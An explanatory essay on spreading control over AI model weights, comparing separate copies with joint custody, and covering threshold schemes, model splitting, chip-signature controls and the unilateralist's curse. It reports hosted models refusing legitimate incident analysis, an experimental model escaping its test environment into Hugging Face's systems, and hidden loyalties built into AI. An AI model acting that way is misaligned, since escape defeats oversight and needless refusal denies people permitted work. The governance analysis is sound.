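# Does Spreading Control over a Capable AI Model Make Unilateral Action More Likely?

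## What it means to spread control over a model

An AI model like those behind chatbots and coding agents is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. For the most capable models, usually only the company that trained them has both.

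A single company that controls a capable AI model can misjudge a danger or give way to pressure, and people outside the company have no vote. Spreading control over several bodies might remedy this, depending on whether it makes a dangerous release or use of the model more or less likely.

Spreading control over a model can mean two opposite arrangements. Suppose that ten organizations share a model. They might hold separate copies, in which case each has the full model and can run it, retrain it or post it on the internet, and the other nine may find out afterwards. Or they might have joint custody, where they lock the model so that nobody can use it until a set number of them agree. With separate copies, a release happens if the least careful organization wants it, while under joint custody with a rule of unanimity it happens only if the most careful one agrees.

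Plans for shared projects can leave open whether members get separate copies of the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which sketches a joint project of allied states, describes two ways to give members access to the finished model. Users could reach it through an online interface, or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed body in each country. The members would be the same either way, but transferring the weights would create separate copies.

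Companies can also create something close to separate copies without any handover, when several of them train models of similar strength and each decides alone what to publish. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), gives an example from 2025. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, flagged its model Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which outscored Opus 4 on general capability benchmarks. Anthropic's caution did not restrict what DeepSeek could publish, although the two models may not have been equally dangerous, since those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk.

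### What there is to control

A holder can do four things with a model that matter for this question. It can run the model, feeding it inputs and using the outputs. It can release the weights to the public or to another party. It can change the model, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data that may add a skill or remove a safeguard. And it can stop the model by shutting down the machines or deleting the file.

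Different parties can hold these powers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access levels. At some of them, outsiders can send requests to a model, or even fine-tune it for their own needs, while the company keeps the weights private. An organization can also have power over a model without holding its weights. For example, the owner of a data center can stop a model from running even if it has no way to change the model. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), control of frontier AI (the most capable current systems) is spread along a chain from the model to the computers, the application and the deployment, and no organization controls the whole chain.

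| Action | Ten separate copies | Joint custody by ten | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Any one holder can | The set number must agree | The run can end, but its effects may last |
| Release the weights | Any one holder can | The set number must agree | No |
| Change the model | Any one holder can, on its own copy | The set number must agree | Yes, if someone kept the earlier version |
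| Stop the model | All ten must stop | Depends on whether consent lapses | Yes, while a copy survives |

Stopping a model works the opposite way from the other three actions. If ten holders have separate copies, the model keeps running as long as one of them continues, even if the other nine quit. Under joint custody, if the holders must approve every run, they can stop the model by withholding approval. If a single approval covers all future runs, someone needs a separate power to stop it.

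Release is the action that nobody can take back, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can easily copy them and run the model on private machines that never contact the developer. The developer then has no way to correct those copies or shut them down. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) explain that a company hosting a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It loses all of these abilities for each downloaded copy. Websites that host models can take down their listings, which the *International AI Safety Report* counts as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

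Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights already released. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights itself, so it was not written by opponents of openness. They also explain that the average downloader's lack of skill offers limited protection, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for ordinary users to download. Toh and Jain cite earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

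Irreversibility, however, does harm only if the model can do harm, and developers can partly influence that before release. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of training data one of the most durable defenses, since nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned, though a user can still supply the missing information later. Some developers may also want irreversibility. *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, an essay by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for joint computation on private data, mentions reporting that US government leverage over hosted models is pushing some developers toward open weights, because then no government can pressure a provider to switch the model off.

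### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A keyholder is a person or body whose consent or access counts towards using, releasing, changing or stopping a model. The approval threshold, *k*, is the number of the *n* keyholders who must agree before an action happens. If *k* = 1, any keyholder can act alone, as with separate copies. If *k* = *n*, all of them must agree. It takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block an action, so four refusals are enough when seven of ten keyholders must agree, while all ten must refuse when one approval is sufficient. A keyholder is pivotal when their choice decides the outcome, given what the others do. Under the seven-of-ten rule, this happens when exactly six of the other nine agree.

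Different actions can have different thresholds. A sensible charter might let two holders halt a model but require eight to release its weights. The holders must also decide what their consent covers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, contrasts a yes-or-no vote before development with conditional approval, in which the parties set measures and binding targets that the finished system must meet. Because people often repurpose AI systems, the paper recommends separate authorization for each use, so approving a model for drug research would not approve it for anything else.

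Thresholds matter because holders make mistakes in two directions. Let *V* be the good an action would do minus the harm. A wrong release is an action that goes ahead although *V* is negative, and the term covers harmful uses as well as the publication of weights. A wrong block is an action that the holders or the rules stop although *V* is positive. Nobody knows *V* in advance, so each holder acts on an estimate. With a threshold of one, the most optimistic holder can act alone, so a harmful action becomes more likely as more well-meaning people are each able to take it. This is called the unilateralist's curse. If the holders must be unanimous, the most pessimistic one can block the action, so useful actions can fail.

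Blocking legitimate uses of a model can do harm that is easy to overlook. In 2026 an experimental OpenAI model got out of its test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team contained the intrusion and tried to analyze the evidence with commercial hosted models. As OpenMined recounts, those models' safeguards refused the material because it contained the kind of malicious commands they are meant to block. The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI that anyone, including an attacker, could use without a provider's permission.

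Unilateral action is anything one holder does without the agreement of the others, whether or not the rules allow it. A threshold prevents it only to the extent that holders are physically unable to act without the required votes. If ten organizations sign a treaty that requires seven votes for a release, but each keeps a full copy of the model in its own data center, the physical threshold is one, because any of them could release the model alone.

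The number of keys can also overstate the number of independent holders. Holders are independent when their errors and compromises do not come from the same source. When one fault, deception or pressure makes several holders err together, their errors have a common cause. In 2025 Anthropic brought in stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, and its *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists, among more than 100 security controls, a requirement that two parties authorize access to the weights. This threshold of two should help against a single rogue employee, but it may amount to a threshold of one against a mistaken decision by the company's leadership, because both parties work under the same management. Sharing a decision can also weaken each person's sense of duty or accountability, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, so ten holders provide fewer than ten checks if each assumes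 that another has read the safety tests.

### Tools that enforce a threshold

Most experience with enforcing such rules in software comes from cryptocurrency. A multisig is a wallet or contract that needs signatures from several keys before it acts. In a three-of-five multisig, the software releases the money once any three of the five keyholders have signed. Each keyholder signs with a separate key and never has to share it.

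In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), token holders vote on how to govern the organization's funds and software. Votes are commonly counted per token rather than per person, so a proposal that passes with a million votes may have been supported by only a handful of people. Some DAOs use software to carry out the result automatically. Others leave that to a multisig, an account that requires approval from several keyholders, so the voters and the keyholders are different people.

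Secret sharing splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them is needed to restore it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the secret, but a single point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require *k* holders instead of two, the method replaces the line with a curve that takes *k* points to determine. Ten organizations could encrypt a model's weights and share the key in this way. However, once they restore the key to use the model, anyone who sees the key or the decrypted weights can act alone from then on.

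One way around that weakness is to divide the model itself. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed that each party hold a different part of the weights. To test how much protection this gives, they measured how much retraining someone would need to recover the model's full performance from part of the weights and all the original training data (or, for game-playing agents, the simulator). Recovery was harder for agents trained by trial and error in video games than for image classifiers, and the difficulty depended more on which weights were missing than on how many. The number of parties needed to use a split model is therefore not fixed, because it depends on which group has the resources to rebuild the parts it lacks. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, pursue a stronger version,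 in which participants train and serve a model together and none of them ever has the full set of weights.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from comparing similar models under a single holder, in separate copies and under joint custody, and counting the wrong releases and wrong blocks over several years. Separate copies are plentiful, since every open-weight release creates them. But there is no known public record of joint custody in which several organizations held a frontier model for years under a lock that none of them could open alone.

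The technical literature is consistent with that absence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted how little work had been done on model splitting for shared governance, and described the approach based on secure hardware as hypothetical. The closest trials since then have involved single computations. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Both sides had to review and sign the code before it could run inside an enclave, a sealed area of a chip that keeps its contents private. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, computing and returning the result took 71 seconds and reaching agreement took the rest.

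In August 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners announced a similar test with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the test questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that each party's code and files were submitted and approved through PySyft. The test applied joint approval to a commercial model, but Google could still run Gemini anywhere else without asking the evaluators.

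Other arrangements come near in different ways:

- Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed frontier models before release, according to a 2023 statement that Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies* quotes. A duty to review is a rule between companies, and it puts no second lock on the weights.
- In 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a short list of organizations known to the US government until it obtained clearance for a broad rollout, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports. In effect two bodies had to agree, but the arrangement lasted weeks.
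- The Pluralis project trains models over the internet on contributors' machines, each of which hosts one stage of the model. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists runs of 7.5 to 13 billion parameters, far below the size of frontier models. *Agora* (2026) gives the 8-billion-parameter model seven stages. Several machines replicate each stage, so a complete model takes one machine from every stage, and any seven machines will not do.

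Most of the evidence therefore has to be indirect, drawn from probability models and voting theory, experiments on people and AI agents, cryptocurrency keys and token votes, and older institutions that require several keyholders. Each differs from control over an AI model in some way that matters. For instance, a thief can spend stolen coins at once, while the harm from a released model may take months to appear and fall on people who held no key. To be useful, a case has to show how many holders there were, how many were physically needed to act, and whether they were independent. It should also show both harmful releases and useful releases that never happened. Nearly every record is lopsided, because harmful releases leave victims and news stories while missed useful ones leave almost no trace. A simple count of incidents will therefore favor whichever arrangement blocks the most releases.

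## Proposals for joint control and the reasons given for them

Some of the main public proposals for joint control restrict access to a model's weights, and others restrict the chips that run models. Only the most modest of them is in regular use.

| Proposal | Who holds the keys | What the keys govern | Approvals needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person access | Employees of one company | Access to the weights | Two | In use |
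| Model splitting | The parties that train a model together | Every training step and every use | All | Tested on small models in 2018 |
| OML | The model's owner, which may be a group | Use of copies on other people's machines | The owner's | An early version detects misuse but cannot block it |
| Joint national ownership | Member states | A shared project and its models | Depends on the charter | Proposed |
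| Weekly signatures | Three international bodies | Whether industrial AI chips keep running | All three | Proposed |
| Jointly signed chip rules | Major states or groups of states | The rules that AI chips enforce | All, or a large majority | Proposed |

### Control over the model

Two-person access resembles a rule that armed forces have long used for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended in 2023 that no employee have standing access to the most sensitive systems. Under this design, an employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time. In its 2025 technical report on the stricter protections introduced with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explains that peer approval makes an intruder who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights.

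Anthropic promised to guard against "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to the systems that process the weights, but it excluded any insider who has such access or can request it for a limited time. The two-person rule may still deter an insider with that access, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections would stop a determined one.

Martic and colleagues wanted model splitting to make every training step and every use require the consent of all the parties. Suppose Alice and Bob share a model made of a series of layers. Alice holds the weights of the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs an input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who completes the calculation. During training, Bob also measures the error and sends back the information Alice needs to correct her layer. If either stops cooperating, the other has an incomplete model.

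Martic and colleagues proposed splitting models in 2018 because encryption was too slow for training large ones. Calculating directly on encrypted numbers took more than 1,000 times as much computation for each multiplication. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate together on numbers that none of them can see, took more than 24 times as much. Splitting adds little computation but gives weaker protection. In many of their tests, restoring a model's full performance after losing one layer took about 40% of the computation used to train it originally. At that rate, a partner in a model that cost $100 million to train could escape the agreement for $40 million, which might stop a university but not a large company. They also thought it likely that much faster ways of retraining exist, and their test models were far smaller than today's frontier models.

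Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) had a different aim in *OML* (short for open, monetizable and loyal). They wanted to let people download a model and run it on their own machines while its owner still decides who may use it. In the full design, a copy works properly only with the owner's permission, which secure chips, encryption or scrambled code might enforce. The first version, OML 1.0, instead trains secret pairs of questions and answers into the model as fingerprints. An owner who suspects a service of running an unauthorized copy can ask it a secret question and check for the matching answer. This may reveal unauthorized use afterwards, but anyone with a copy can still run it, so OML 1.0 amounts to separate copies with a means of detection. It spreads control over permissions only if the owner is a group, which then has to choose its own threshold.

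Under joint national ownership, several states would share control of a whole project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution, supported by its member states, with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Development would happen in one place, and the members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The joint project of allied states described earlier is a looser version. In such projects, each state typically exercises its control through a vote on a governing body. If the only data center is in one member's territory, however, that member could seize the model regardless of the vote.

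### Control over the chips

Other proposals would control the hardware instead of the weights. In *d/acc* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested fitting industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives signatures from three major international bodies every week. At least one of the three would have no military affiliation. Consumer devices would be exempt. The aim was to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, giving people time to prepare.

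Any of the three bodies could halt the world's industrial AI by withholding its signature. The same signatures would work on every device, so the bodies could not keep one army's machines running while shutting down everyone else's. Buterin wanted this feature because he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety laws.

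The bodies also cannot single out a dangerous user, because the design is all-or-nothing. In an ordinary week, their signatures would permit both medical research and a secret weapons program, and they could not stop the weapons program without stopping the research too. The scheme would not prevent anyone from copying weights either. A company could still publish a model on its own, and people could run it on consumer hardware if it was small enough. Buterin said he would support the idea if legal liability proved too weak, and he called both measures temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

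A more elaborate proposal would let states write the rules that chips enforce. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a security processor on each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or block certain computations, such as training a model above a set size before it has passed safety checks. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) worked out how several states might control such rules together. The hardware still needs development, and in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly backed research program to produce it.

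In the basic design, manufacturers would build into each chip the public keys of a few approvers, which would be major states or groups of states. The chip would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after about three months, for example, so that users would have to install the latest version. If the approvers had not agreed on new rules by then, the chips would lock down, and a single state could use that threat to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the current rules. With three approvers, any one could still block a change, but it would take two to block an extension.

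Lowering the threshold for extensions to one would remove the threat of a shutdown, but a state could then sign a stricter set of rules along with everyone else and secretly extend the old rules for its own data centers. One possible remedy is to keep the signing keys in devices that number every approval, so that no state can issue two conflicting ones. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

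Requiring unanimity here lets the most risk-tolerant keyholder block a new restriction, whereas in Buterin's scheme it lets the most cautious one stop the chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie expect a larger group to contain a more risk-tolerant member, so adding keyholders would make new safety rules harder to pass. A cautious state could use the same veto to keep an existing restriction in place. The effect of spreading control therefore depends on what happens when the keyholders disagree.

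States could also choose a threshold below unanimity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open whether some key states or a large majority of all participants would sign. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept a vote they could lose, because other states might slow down the type of chip that one state uses most or force a leading state to share its technology. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an update could change how chips accept future updates, so a coalition that met the threshold once might lower it for good.

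No such agreement could permanently bind a state that makes its own chips. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges, the state could resume making unrestricted ones. That would take time, however, and Aarne and Petrie count the delay as an advantage because it gives other states a chance to react.

### Arguments for spreading control

Advocates and critics of spreading control often have different arrangements in mind, so both may be right. Someone who supports published weights as a check on powerful companies is defending separate copies, while someone who objects that a committee would react too slowly is criticizing joint custody.

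The best-known argument for spreading control is that a single holder could use AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop it in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought. People who attempt coups have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI systems could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials. The head of a state or company might command an AI workforce that obeys only that person. Developers might build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use. A small group might have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's at weapons design, strategy or hacking. The report's recommendations include auditing systems for hidden loyalties and sharing AI capabilities among several independent parties.

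Giving rivals separate copies of the model would end exclusive access, since each could use its copy to defend itself. Joint custody would prevent any one person from commanding the model alone, but the keyholders as a group would still have exclusive access, so it protects outsiders only if the keyholders do not collude. Neither arrangement removes a hidden loyalty in the model, because every copy would contain it and keyholders might approve the model without noticing it.

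States have a related reason to want joint control. Aarne and Petrie worry that a country with a strong military that is falling behind in AI might use force while it still has the advantage. Giving that country a lasting say in the rules for AI chips could make force less tempting. Sharing copies of the model could also narrow the gap, but it would give the country no say over what a rival did next.

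Whether such a country would keep to an agreement depends on what it could gain by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that can either preserve the current balance of power or race for dominance. Suppose that each bloc values winning the race 1.5 times as much as the current balance, and that the first to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning. Believing that a race carried a 10% risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both in the agreement. But a bloc that thought the danger was exaggerated would have more reason to break it. The model also has only two players, and in an agreement among ten states, any of the ten might leave.

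Joint control could also catch mistakes. If one company overlooks a danger that another notices, the second can prevent the release only under joint control. People who mainly fear that useful applications will be blocked have reason to prefer separate copies, since one holder can go ahead when another is too cautious.

A government that wants to obtain a model needs to coerce only one holder if each has a separate copy, but under joint custody it must coerce enough keyholders to meet the threshold. That protection is weak if all the keyholders live under the same government. If the government wants to shut a model down, separate copies are harder to suppress. Under Buterin's scheme, it could stop the chips by pressuring one of the three bodies.

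### Arguments against spreading control

Critics worry that more holders mean more places from which a model can leak. Ammann and Dalrymple, who favor broad deployment, accept that it makes theft, sabotage and misuse of AI systems more likely. The objection is strongest when each holder has a full copy, because a thief can choose the one with the weakest security. A model split among the holders is harder to steal, since the thief must break into several organizations or pay to retrain the missing part.

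Jointly controlled chips do not necessarily give the same protection. Changing the rules might require every state's signature, but Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model from the protected system may require tampering with only one device. The number of signatures required is therefore a poor guide to how many people must cooperate, or how many devices must fail, before the weights leak.

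The objection that shared control is slow applies mainly to joint custody. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that more approvers would take longer to agree on new rules, which could be a serious problem when the technology changes quickly. Even a refusal would not take effect immediately. Under Buterin's scheme, chips could keep running for up to a week on the last set of signatures. With flexHEG rules that last three months, a user could delay a new restriction until the old rules expired.

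Delay could be especially harmful if one keyholder cheats. A state that secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving every other state bound by them. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement without locks might be more stable. States would use the chips only to prove that they were following the rules, and if one state broke the rules, the others could immediately do the same. Any state would be physically able to break the rules alone, but fear of retaliation might deter it. This works only if the others detect the violation before it does irreversible harm.

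Critics also object that shared control makes it unclear who is responsible. If one of ten separate copies leaks, investigators may not know which holder to blame, although a different fingerprint in each copy could help identify the source. Joint custody leaves better evidence, because a signature proves who approved an action. Proving that a party did not sign something is much harder. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it would probably require evidence from every device that contains the party's private key, so a state accused of secretly extending old rules might struggle to prove its innocence.

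Even with a clear record of approvals, it may be unclear who should pay for the harm. Buterin would make users liable first, with some liability for the companies that develop and deploy AI, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. The three bodies in his signature scheme do not fit easily into any of these groups. Each week they would approve the operation of every industrial AI chip in the world without knowing what any chip was computing.

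## How the number of people able to act alone changes the risk

If ten organizations hold separate copies of a model, any one of them can cause a harmful release by mistakenly judging that releasing it would do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes how fast this danger grows with the number of people able to act. In the paper's analysis, everyone means well and wants the same outcome, so all the harm comes from honest misjudgment.

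One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The case of the *Progressive* is harder to judge. The staff of this American magazine pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in 1979. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and all four had kept it secret. The staff accepted that publication might help other countries build the bomb, but thought ending the secrecy around nuclear policy was worth that risk.

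### How the risk grows

Suppose *N* people can each take an action, and none of them knows its true value, *V*. Each person forms an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors are independent of one another.

If the action is harmful, *V* is negative, and a person takes it only when their error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. Call the chance of that *p*. The chance that one person holds back is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them hold back is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. In every other case somebody acts, so the chance that the harmful action happens is:

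P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues consider an action with a true value of −1, where the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (about two-thirds of them are smaller than 1 in either direction). A person acts only if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that all hold back is 0.84 to the fourth power, or about 50%, so the chance that at least one acts is also about 50%. With five people, it rises to 58%. The paper reports that the risk passes one half at four people, though the formula gives 49.9%.

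| People able to act alone | *V* = −1 | *V* = −2 | *V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |

The columns differ so much because the risk depends on the size of the harm relative to people's errors. With ten people, it is very unlikely that any of them would take an action that is three standard deviations of error worse than doing nothing. But a potential catastrophe can still belong in the first column if informed people's estimates of it vary as widely as the harm itself, which may well be true of a new AI model. As *N* grows, the risk climbs toward certainty in every column, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it, in which case nobody can misjudge the action badly enough to take it.

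Separate copies do have the advantage that useful actions rarely fail to happen. If the true value is +1, a single person wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but three people all hold back only 0.4% of the time. Going from one holder to three therefore removes nearly all the wrong blocks, while wrong releases of an action worth −1 rise from 16% to 40%. Going from three holders to ten removes hardly any more wrong blocks, and wrong releases rise to 82%. (If the action needs everyone's consent, the numbers swap places.)

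The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organizations that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, each of which judges a tricky decision correctly 90% of the time. All ten get it right only 35% of the time. If criticism from inside and outside each group cut its error rate from 10% to 3%, all ten would get it right 74% of the time. Real holders are not equally reliable, however, and the essay points out that the less reliable and more risk-tolerant groups will take most of the actions and may also carry them out badly.

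When error rates differ, one careless holder can add more risk than many careful ones. If nine holders each have a 1% chance of wrongly releasing the model, the chance that at least one does is about 9%. Adding a tenth holder with a 30% chance raises the total to 36%. There may also be more holders than organizations, since each employee who can copy the weights alone is another person able to act.

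A single company can face the same risk if it reconsiders a release repeatedly. If its errors are independent each time, a company that considers a release ten times runs the same risk as ten companies that each consider it once, because one decision to release is enough. In practice a company's later judgments will resemble its earlier ones, so the risk should grow more slowly than it would with independent errors.

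### The winner's curse and the careful agent

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose five bidders estimate the value of an object worth $100 to each of them, with errors that have a standard deviation of $10. Their estimates average $100, but the highest of the five averages about $112. If everyone bids their own estimate, the winner will usually overpay, and by more as the number of bidders grows. Experienced bidders can avoid this by bidding less than they think the object is worth, because winning would mean that everyone else's estimate was lower.

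A person's decision to act alone matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, because otherwise somebody else will act anyway. The others' restraint is evidence that the action is a bad idea, so a careful person estimates its value on the assumption that nobody else thought it should be taken.

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much caution this requires when the values of possible actions follow a bell curve around zero, with the same spread as the errors. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four agents, only above 1. An agent whose estimate is 0.54 should expect a true value of about half that, 0.27, because most actions are worth little either way. But the agent's decision matters only if the other agent's estimate was below 0.54, and accounting for that lowers the expected value to zero, which is why 0.54 is the threshold.

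For four agents facing an action worth −1, the higher bar cuts the risk from 50% to 9%. They would also miss an action worth +1 about 6% of the time, up from less than 0.1%. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical agents who can't communicate all follow the best shared rule, none of them can improve the result by departing from it alone.

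The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is a problem only for naive agents. It imagines scientists who each receive a private hint, correct 75% of the time, about whether publishing a risky paper would do good. Suppose they all plan to publish if their hint is favorable. One scientist's choice then matters only if no one else publishes, which would mean that everyone else received an unfavorable hint, so that scientist should stay silent. But if they all stay silent for this reason, their silence reveals nothing about their hints, and each should go back to trusting their own. One stable solution is for scientists with favorable hints to publish at random, each with a probability of about 15% if there are 15 scientists.

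By the essay's formulas, the 15 scientists would then publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% for naive scientists. Adding more scientists would not raise this risk, which would settle at about 42%. So the risk need not approach certainty as the group grows. But 42% is still high, and the scientists would also fail to publish a useful paper 18% of the time. Even by the essay's account, a simple majority vote would do much better.

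Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can reason like this in practice. Few real decisions come with numerical values, and an agent needs at least a rough idea of how many others could act. A company that does not know who else has a copy of a model, or is close to training an equivalent, cannot work out how cautious to be.

### Sharing information and deferring to the group

The people able to act could tell one another what they know instead of each correcting for the others' silence. In the model, the best joint estimate is the average of the individual estimates. Four people who pool their estimates would take an action worth −1 only 2% of the time.

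People often cannot pool information so completely. They may not know who else is able to act, and telling the others can be dangerous, as with instructions for making a virus spread through the air. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a 2018 paper on biology, adds that scientists' incentives discourage them from seeking early advice. Competing AI companies have a similar reason to keep quiet. Even fully informed people may disagree, because they seldom start from the same beliefs. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they do start from the same beliefs and know one another's conclusions.

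The remaining remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group decide what happens, which Bostrom and colleagues put as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest person may act, the risk falls to that of a single person, however many others there are. For four people, the remedies compare as follows:

| Rule | Harmful action (*V* = −1) goes ahead | Useful action (*V* = +1) does not happen |
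|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 0 | 50% | Less than 0.1% |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 1 | 9% | 6% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 16% |
| All four pool their estimates | 2% | 2% |

Choosing one person at random to decide protects the group from its most optimistic member, but ignores what the others know. Bostrom and colleagues prefer that people follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If people cannot communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go and act only if a majority would approve. Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back without a law requiring it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

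National laws, however, may only move the problem from individuals to countries, because if each country decides for itself whether to allow something, the most optimistic country decides for the world.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions already control the problem in much of ordinary life. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on to the next stage, because later trials exist to catch side effects. A market benefits from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong sees more need for caution where such protection is missing, namely with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups.

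The malaria example also applies to a model that a company offers through its own online service, because the company can still withdraw the model later. If the company publishes the weights, it loses that option.

### The case for mavericks

Some people whom later generations admire would have achieved less if they had deferred to the group. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if everyone in the past had deferred. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing.

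They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. Past societies may also have been so hostile to independent thinking that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance, in which case whether to remove it now depends on whether that hostility has gone. The working paper adds that humanity may have been lucky. Many separate decisions to pursue new knowledge might amount to a single large bet on science, so a long run of good results would be weaker evidence than it looks.

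*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, replies that dissenters still face hostility and risk punishment, lost funding and the disapproval of their friends. It argues that a general rule of deference would slow progress further. Its examples of useful mavericks include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, Stanislav Petrov and Ignaz Semmelweis.

Most of these are weak counterexamples. The model covers only people who want the same thing, but Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, were resisting people with opposite aims. Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false, prevented an action instead of taking one, so his case supports letting one person block an action. Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, fits better, since his colleagues presumably also wanted their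 patients to live. But a hospital could have abandoned handwashing if it hadn't worked. The essay concedes that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though it says the harms there are widely understood and well-meaning individuals play at most a minor part.

Whistleblowers raise a different difficulty. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the result might change if outsiders could also vote, since many of them would have wanted the information.

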